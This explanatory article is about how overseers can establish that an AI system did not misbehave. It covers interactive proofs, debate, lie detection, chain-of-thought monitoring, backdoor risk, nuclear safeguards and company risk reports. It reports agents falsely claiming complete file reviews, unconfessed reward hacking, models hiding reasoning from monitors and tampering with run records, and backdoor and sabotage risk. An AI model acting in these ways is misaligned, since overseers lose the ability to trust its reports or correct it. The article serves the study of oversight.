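Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of claims, NP and co-NP. A claim is in NP if, whenever it is true, a short certificate that anyone can check quickly shows that it is true. A claim is in co-NP if, whenever it is false, a certificate like this shows that it is false. For example, "some input makes the system print the password" is in NP, while "no input makes the system print the password" and "a credit score never depends on religion" are in co-NP.

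Some negative claims have short certificates. A number is prime if nothing divides it except 1 and itself, and in 1975 Vaughan Pratt found a certificate for this that a computer can check quickly. But most theorists believe that the hardest claims in co-NP have no short certificates. An overseer who only reads what the prover sends is therefore at a disadvantage with negative claims, and can do much better by asking questions.

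### How a liar can prove a negative

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example in 1986. A graph is a set of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. To show that they are not, the prover would have to rule out every possible renumbering, and there are about 2.7 × 10^32 of these for graphs with 30 dots.

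Take two graphs with six dots each. The lines of graph A form a hexagon and those of graph B form two separate triangles, so in both graphs every dot has two lines. The prover says that the graphs are not isomorphic, and the overseer tests this as follows:

1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The overseer renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
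3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The overseer compares the answer with the coin.

The prover can always answer correctly here, because no renumbering turns a hexagon into two triangles. Suppose instead that the prover is lying and B is just A with different numbers. Random renumberings of A and B are then equally likely to produce any given result. The result therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. Its chance of answering all 20 rounds correctly is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. If it did so, an overseer who began 99% sure that the prover was lying should now put that probability at about 0.01%.

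The overseer doesn't have to trust the prover and does very little work. But the result of the coin flip has to stay secret, because a prover that could read the overseer's memory would answer correctly every time, even if its claim were false.

### Proving that a count is zero

A few years later Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method that can prove many more negatives, because it lets a prover show how many inputs have some property. If the property is misbehaviour, the prover must show that the number is zero.

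Suppose a program takes two bits, *x* and *y*, and misbehaves only when both are 1. The formula *xy* equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is 1. A dishonest prover says the sum is 0. The two sides work modulo 101, keeping only remainders after division by 101.

1. The overseer asks for a formula in *x* alone, with both values of *y* already added up. The true formula is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false one, say 2*x* − 1, whose values add up to 0.
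2. The overseer picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and substitutes it for *x*. The false formula gives 79 and the true one gives 40. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the prover had at most one chance in 101 that they would agree.
3. The prover now has to defend 79 as the sum of 40*y* over both values of *y*. It sends another false formula, and the overseer picks a random *y*. This time the overseer works out 40*y* directly and sees that the prover's formula gives something else, again unless the prover is lucky.

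The lie goes undetected at most about 2% of the time, and a larger modulus can make that chance as small as the overseer wants. Each input bit requires one round, so the overseer needs only 100 rounds for a program that takes 100 bits, even though it has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs.

Adi Shamir then extended the method to every question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, includes all of NP and co-NP.

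The method rarely suits an agent's account of its conduct. The overseer needs an exact formula for misbehaviour that gives an answer even for numbers, such as 40, that are not real inputs. Nobody has such a formula for "outside its task". The protocol also establishes only what follows from data that both sides already hold. Whether an agent sent an email in March doesn't follow from any formula, so somebody has to check the records. In general, an honest prover would also have to add up all 10^30 cases, which no AI system can do. If somebody can state the requirement exactly, as with proof-carrying code, an untrusted author may be able to supply an ordinary proof that the overseer can check without asking questions.

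### Setting one system against another

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that keeps the hostile questioning but doesn't need the formula. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect, but only questions in NP by checking a single adviser's evidence.

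Debate suits negative claims because the opponent needs only one counterexample. If one system argues that a program has no security hole, the other can point to a line that contains one, and the judge has to understand that line rather than the whole program. If the opponent has an incentive to find a hole but finds none, how much this supports the claim depends on how good the opponent is at finding holes.

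The main theoretical difficulty is that a debater can hide a false step where nobody can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number has no factor in a certain range, and supports this by splitting the range in two and claiming that neither half contains a factor. If the claim is false, one of the halves contains a factor. But finding factors of such numbers can be too hard for either side, so the opponent has to guess which half to attack. After ten splits, the opponent has about one chance in a thousand of having guessed right every time. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

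Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in 2025. Their opponent assigns a probability to each step instead of finding the false one, and the other debater wins only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong. In the factor example, the opponent can say that each half is equally likely to contain the factor, and a debater who doesn't know where it is can't show otherwise. The guarantee requires an honest argument that is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. Many real arguments may lack that property.

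Debate has had moderate success in experiments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate improved on the judge answering alone mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

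None of these debaters was hiding anything about itself. If an overseer used debate to ask whether a model has a backdoor, both debaters would probably be copies of that model. Both might be ignorant of the backdoor, or both might have been trained not to mention it. In either case, the opponent's silence would add no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

### What "I did nothing else" is worth

Most agents report on their work in ordinary prose, which an overseer can treat as a court treats testimony. If an innocent system would say "I did nothing else" with probability *a*, and a guilty one with probability *b*, then the statement multiplies the odds of guilt by *b*/*a*.

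Suppose the overseer starts with a suspicion of 10%, and innocent systems make the statement 98% of the time. If guilty systems make it 90% of the time, hearing it lowers the suspicion only to 9.3%. If they make it 20% of the time, the suspicion falls to 2.2%. The sceptics are right about a system that always denies everything, because it would make the statement at least as often when guilty as when innocent. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave this way.

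Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured something close to *b*. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review. All the files fit into the models' working memory. They then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

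Agents touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they explicitly claimed a complete review 409 times (52.8%), didn't mention the gap 213 times and admitted it 152 times. Even if agents that touched every file had always claimed a complete review, they would have been only 1.9 times as likely to make that claim as agents that skipped some.

| Model | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Most that the claim can multiply the odds of a complete review | Largest possible share of such claims that were true |
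|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 10.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.1% | 2.9 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 1.7 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.4 | 55% |
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 1.9 | 47% |

The last column also depends on how often each model completed the review. Gemini missed at least one file in each of its 40 runs, so all 22 of its claims were false. Grok's claims were the most reliable, partly because it made so few. In two thirds of its incomplete reviews, it just didn't mention the gap.

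A report that disclosed no gap was even weaker evidence of a complete review than a claim of completeness. Across all the models, 80.4% of incomplete reviews disclosed no gap, so the absence of a disclosure can raise the odds that a review was complete by a factor of at most 1.24. An admission of a gap is much stronger evidence, since an agent that has read everything has little reason to say it hasn't.

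Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. They designed the jobs to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. An overseer with a record of opened files doesn't need the agent's claim, but this experiment shows that the claim would be weak evidence without that record.

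### Rewarding confession

Developers can try to lower *b* through training. In late 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a separate confession of where it fell short of its instructions. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a successor to this method, explains that OpenAI kept the reward for an honest confession separate from the reward for the task. A model that cheated on a test could keep its reward for the test and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

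OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of its misbehaviour that it didn't confess to also depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess in about 9% of those, so asking for a confession had a detection power of about 91%. If it misbehaved in a tenth of the cases, it failed to confess in 44% of those, and the detection power was 56%.

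The training also needs a grader that can determine what happened. If the grader misses a misdeed, it will reward a confession that leaves that misdeed out, so training may teach the model to admit what graders can find and deny the rest. An overseer most needs confessions of the misdeeds that graders can't find.

Other work suggests that honesty learned on easy cases can spread to harder ones. *Split Personality Training* describes a 2025 experiment in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives, even under adversarial conditions. The paper's own method puts an "honest persona" in an adapter that is switched off while the model does its normal work. Training the persona therefore can't change how the model does that work, so developers don't have to give up performance to get honesty.

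Similar earlier training has not solved the problem. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came later, but they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and disclosed no gap in 93.6% of those runs.

### Whether the system knows

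A sincere denial can be false because the system doesn't know the truth, which is especially likely when the question is about what it *would* do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would misbehave, for example by giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then measured the actual rates in nine sets of tests.

The correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and the average of *other* models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect a reasonable picture of how AI assistants behave in general, but very little about how one model differs from another.

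On tests where a high rate was harmful, the models also estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time, whatever the subject. The frontier models in the study did no better than the small ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should take a model's answer of "I would not" as reassurance.

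*Split Personality Training* cites other experiments which found that models have some privileged access to their own states. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to report on a state that is active while it answers, but its rate of misbehaviour over thousands of situations isn't represented anywhere at that moment. A model is better placed to report on work it has just finished, since the record is usually still in its context. The agents that claimed to have read unopened files, for example, had the evidence against those claims in their own context.

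### Catching the lie

Even if a guilty system denies everything, an overseer might be able to detect the lie. In 2023 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies using only questions. After a model made a suspect statement, they asked it a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, mostly unrelated to the statement, and used a simple statistical formula to judge from the answers whether it had lied. They fitted the formula to lies that one model had been instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models and on some lies told without instruction.

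Detectors that read a model's activations can work as well, but both kinds have trouble with unfamiliar lies. In 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues collected more than 70,000 lies and honest replies from four open models. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't recognise from the conversation. An agent that denies a secret side effect is telling that kind of lie.

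A lie detector also can't catch a false statement that the system believes. An agent that believes its script deleted nothing may pass the test, even if it never checked and the files are gone.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers value this text because a model writes it to solve the problem, not to give an account of itself. If a model can't plan something complicated without writing the plan down, a chain of thought with no such plan is evidence that the model didn't make one.

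*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a system's written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity, and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at that point.

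The argument fails if models can reason without writing their reasoning down, or can choose what they write. The second danger still looked small in March 2026, when OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought on request, which it called good news.

By December the outlook was worse on both counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider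 range of tasks and roughly estimated the limit at 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. But when the agents tried to tamper with their own run records, their reasoning about it stayed readable.

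The decline seems to be partly a by-product of making better models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their first stage of training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI told the technology news site The Stack that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

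Developers can also damage the evidence directly by rewarding reasoning that looks good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks for getting a high score without doing the task) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If an overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model hacked and notices every hack it mentions, reasoning that mentions no hack would lower that suspicion to 1.2% at the start of the run, but only to 3.9% at the end.

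How strongly clean reasoning counts as evidence that nothing happened now depends on the misdeed. A model can delete a colleague's file without long deliberation, so finding no mention of the deletion in its reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. A sabotage plan that would take a person several days to work out is still likely to leave traces in the reasoning, because it is well beyond what the best models have been able to do without writing out their thoughts.

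Training may restore some of the monitorability that has been lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They don't use a monitor in training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because it had learned to write less and another because it had learned to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method encourages a model to write down more of its thinking, but a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing keeps that ability.

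## Dispute: how much assurance is enough

Searches, logs and audits always leave some chance that the event happened, so an overseer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Some accept that the event didn't happen once reasonable checks find no sign of it. Others want to know that the suspect *could not* have done it and can't do it in future. Similarly, a cautious homeowner might hire a locksmith whose past customers have never had a burglary, while a more cautious one would want a lock that the locksmith can't open.

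Suppliers find it much harder to prove that they lack a capacity than to pass a check, partly because being able to do their job often gives them that capacity. For example, anyone who can train a model can train a backdoor into it.

### The price of a mistake

Suppose a clean model would bring its user a gain of *V*, and a backdoored one would cause a loss of *L*. If *p* is the probability of a backdoor, the user gains on average as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is larger than *pL*, which means

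*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

A company that wants a model to answer its emails might put the loss from a backdoor at 50 times the gain from using the model, so it can accept a backdoor probability of about 2%. If its initial estimate is 10%, a clean scan is enough if the scan's detection power is at least 82%. An army might put the loss at 10,000 times the gain, so it needs a probability below 0.01%. Starting from the same 10%, it would need a scan with a detection power of 99.91%, which nobody has demonstrated for backdoors in language models.

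The army could reduce the loss instead. If it runs the model on an isolated network and has officers approve every action, the loss from a backdoor might be only 50 times the gain, and the 82% scan would be enough again. Taking away a capacity can therefore make up for a weak search, although the restrictions usually make the model less useful.

The formula counts only the user's own gains and losses. If much of the loss would fall on other people, they may reasonably want a stricter limit than the user would choose.

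### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with this problem for decades. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check that none has gone missing. Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Their earlier visits were very unlikely to detect material that Iraq hadn't declared.

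In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A country that adopts it must report on everything from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must open other buildings on its nuclear sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and have a laboratory check the cloths for microscopic particles of enriched uranium.

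Once both agreements are in force, the IAEA can work towards a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Its analysts check the country's declarations against inspection results, satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. They must find no sign that the country has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities anywhere on its territory. This can take years. Japan first received the conclusion in 2004, more than four years after its protocol took effect. The IAEA then reconsiders the conclusion every year, because a country could start a secret programme at any time. In the early 2020s, just over 70 of the 130 or so countries with both agreements had the broader conclusion. The IAEA had not finished evaluating the others, which does not mean it suspected them.

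For declared material, inspectors can calculate how large a theft they could miss. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft from the accounts alone only if it reached about 263 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

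No similar calculation is possible for hidden factories, because nobody knows what share of them the analysts would notice. The broader conclusion is therefore a judgement that the evidence fits together and that a secret programme would probably have left some sign.

The broader conclusion is also a judgement about what a country is doing, regardless of what it could do. Japan has the broader conclusion even though it has an enrichment plant and owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, mostly stored in Europe, enough for 5,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Other governments have held Iran to a stricter standard. The 2015 nuclear deal limited its uranium stockpile and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb. In 2025 the United States demanded that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and Iran refused.

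Iraq also shows what can happen when an overseer rejects a true negative. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, denying that it had banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain thought the inspections insufficient and invaded within two weeks. American investigators then searched the country and found no revived programme either.

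### Nvidia's chips in China

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked it for evidence that its H20 chips held no backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator had some reason to ask, because members of the US Congress had proposed making exported AI chips report their location. But the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

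Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a blog post that the chips had no kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. The point about hackers is a good argument that Nvidia wouldn't *want* a backdoor, but the denial was weak evidence because a company acting under secret orders would issue the same one.

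Chinese engineers could have tested part of the claim themselves by running the chips on an isolated network for several months and recording the traffic. If they had found nothing suspicious, that would have been fairly good evidence that the chips don't report home unprompted, but almost no evidence against a switch that waits for a secret signal.

They could also have ground a chip down layer by layer and photographed its circuits. The largest chip in the same family has about 80 billion transistors, which software could check in 22 hours at a million a second. It would be harder to work out which circuits ought to be there, because the full design is a trade secret. Even perfect photographs might not be enough, because in 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues designed a way to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the wiring looking normal.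 Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

Photographing the layers destroys the chip, so engineers can photograph only a sample. Sampling would work well if Nvidia had put the same backdoor in every chip. But if somebody had altered one chip in a thousand, engineers who destroyed 300 would have only a 26% chance of finding an altered one.

Nvidia could have helped by showing the regulator its designs and letting engineers rebuild the firmware, the software that runs on the chip, from source code. Neither step would have shown that Nvidia couldn't add a backdoor later, because it also writes the updates. Customers could refuse all updates, but would then keep any security holes the updates fix. They could also permanently disconnect the chips from outside networks, which would block remote signals whether or not a backdoor existed. China was trying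 to promote its own chip industry, so better evidence might not have changed the outcome.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government had a similar dispute with one of its suppliers in 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

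He acted under a 2018 law on the security of government technology. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person "may" sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise manipulate it, for purposes such as disrupting its use. The government therefore didn't have to show that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. It argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

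Anthropic answered in its court filings that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch, that its staff could not reach a copy of Claude running on the military's systems, and that it could not change that copy without the government's cooperation. An auditor could test much of this by checking the network for outside connections and comparing the fingerprint of the weights from week to week.

But an unchanged file still contains whatever Anthropic trained into it. The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic openly acknowledges, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way, and this disagreement left the department unsure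 whether the model would work as needed.

The appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

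A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Both courts were deciding whether officials had acted lawfully, so neither ruling settles whether Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the advance notice that Congress required, whereas the majority held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. CCIA, a trade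 association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms, although Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat.

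The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

Replacing the supplier doesn't address a concern about the power to shape a model, because any company that trains a model has that power. The contract term wouldn't have addressed it either, since a company can sign and still train in a restriction. The government can reasonably reply that a supplier's refusal to accept the term is evidence about how it might use its power. The argument is then partly about Anthropic's intentions, so inspecting the weights could not settle it.

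### The laboratories' own verdicts

AI developers also make negative claims about themselves. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reached much the same conclusion about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It states that Anthropic does not believe the model has dangerous, coherent goals or can deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

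Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence that the model could not have undermined those tests. It adds that the model has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out long tasks. Internal monitoring and security controls are supposed to limit the damage if the company is wrong. The evidence about the model's limited abilities gets weaker as models improve.

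By August the argument had become more formal. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have unnoticed, seriously harmful aims across most situations. Four lines of evidence support this claim, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic describes each line as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

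Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10%, and each of the other three lines of evidence halves the odds. The chance then falls to 1.4%. But if all three would fail in the same way, for example because they depend on tests that the models can recognise, they may together halve the odds only once, which leaves a 5.3% chance. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

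ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Its rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after the company disclosed the eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier. It had given the earlier, more favourable rating without knowing about the gap.

### Outside review

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, has often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small case of mistaking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. And it had overlooked the possibility that AI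 could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence, since many people were using the model and such an achievement would be hard to miss. It would be much weaker evidence about something a model was hiding.

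For an earlier review about sabotage, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, and wrote a second review of each to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew again on the non-public evidence from the sabotage review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less evidence about the August report, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions.

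Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for a second review of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk the review was meant to assess. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether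 its findings depended on them. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" company claims. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, better access will help evaluators find mistakes but won't by itself give them a residual bound.

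### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the claim covers | Detection power | Who checks | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | One country, reviewed every year | Calculable for declared material, unknown for hidden sites | An international agency with treaty rights | A secret bomb, or a needless war |
| H20 chips | Every chip sold, and its later updates | Unmeasured | A regulator whose government favours local chips | Spying or sabotage, or the loss of useful chips |
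| Claude at the Pentagon | Current and future versions | Potentially high for remote access, unmeasured for hidden behaviour | The customer, with courts reviewing legality | A failed operation, or the loss of a useful supplier |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company's models up to a stated date | Partly measured, but lower if models recognise tests | The company, with reviews by METR | A catastrophe, or unnecessary delay |

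The IAEA has the strongest position of these checkers because a country with an Additional Protocol has accepted inspections in advance, and the agency answers to many governments that distrust one another. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decides what METR may publish. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The Chinese regulator and the Pentagon were independent of the companies they doubted, but each belonged to a government with other reasons to want a particular answer.

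Errors also harm different people. The Pentagon would suffer directly if Claude failed during an operation, so it has good reason to be strict, though wrongly excluding a supplier would also harm others. Anthropic would lose money by delaying a safe model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. If Anthropic considered only its own gains and losses when judging the evidence, it would accept more risk than those people might want. People outside the company therefore have a strong interest in who sets the threshold and whether it is set before the results come in.
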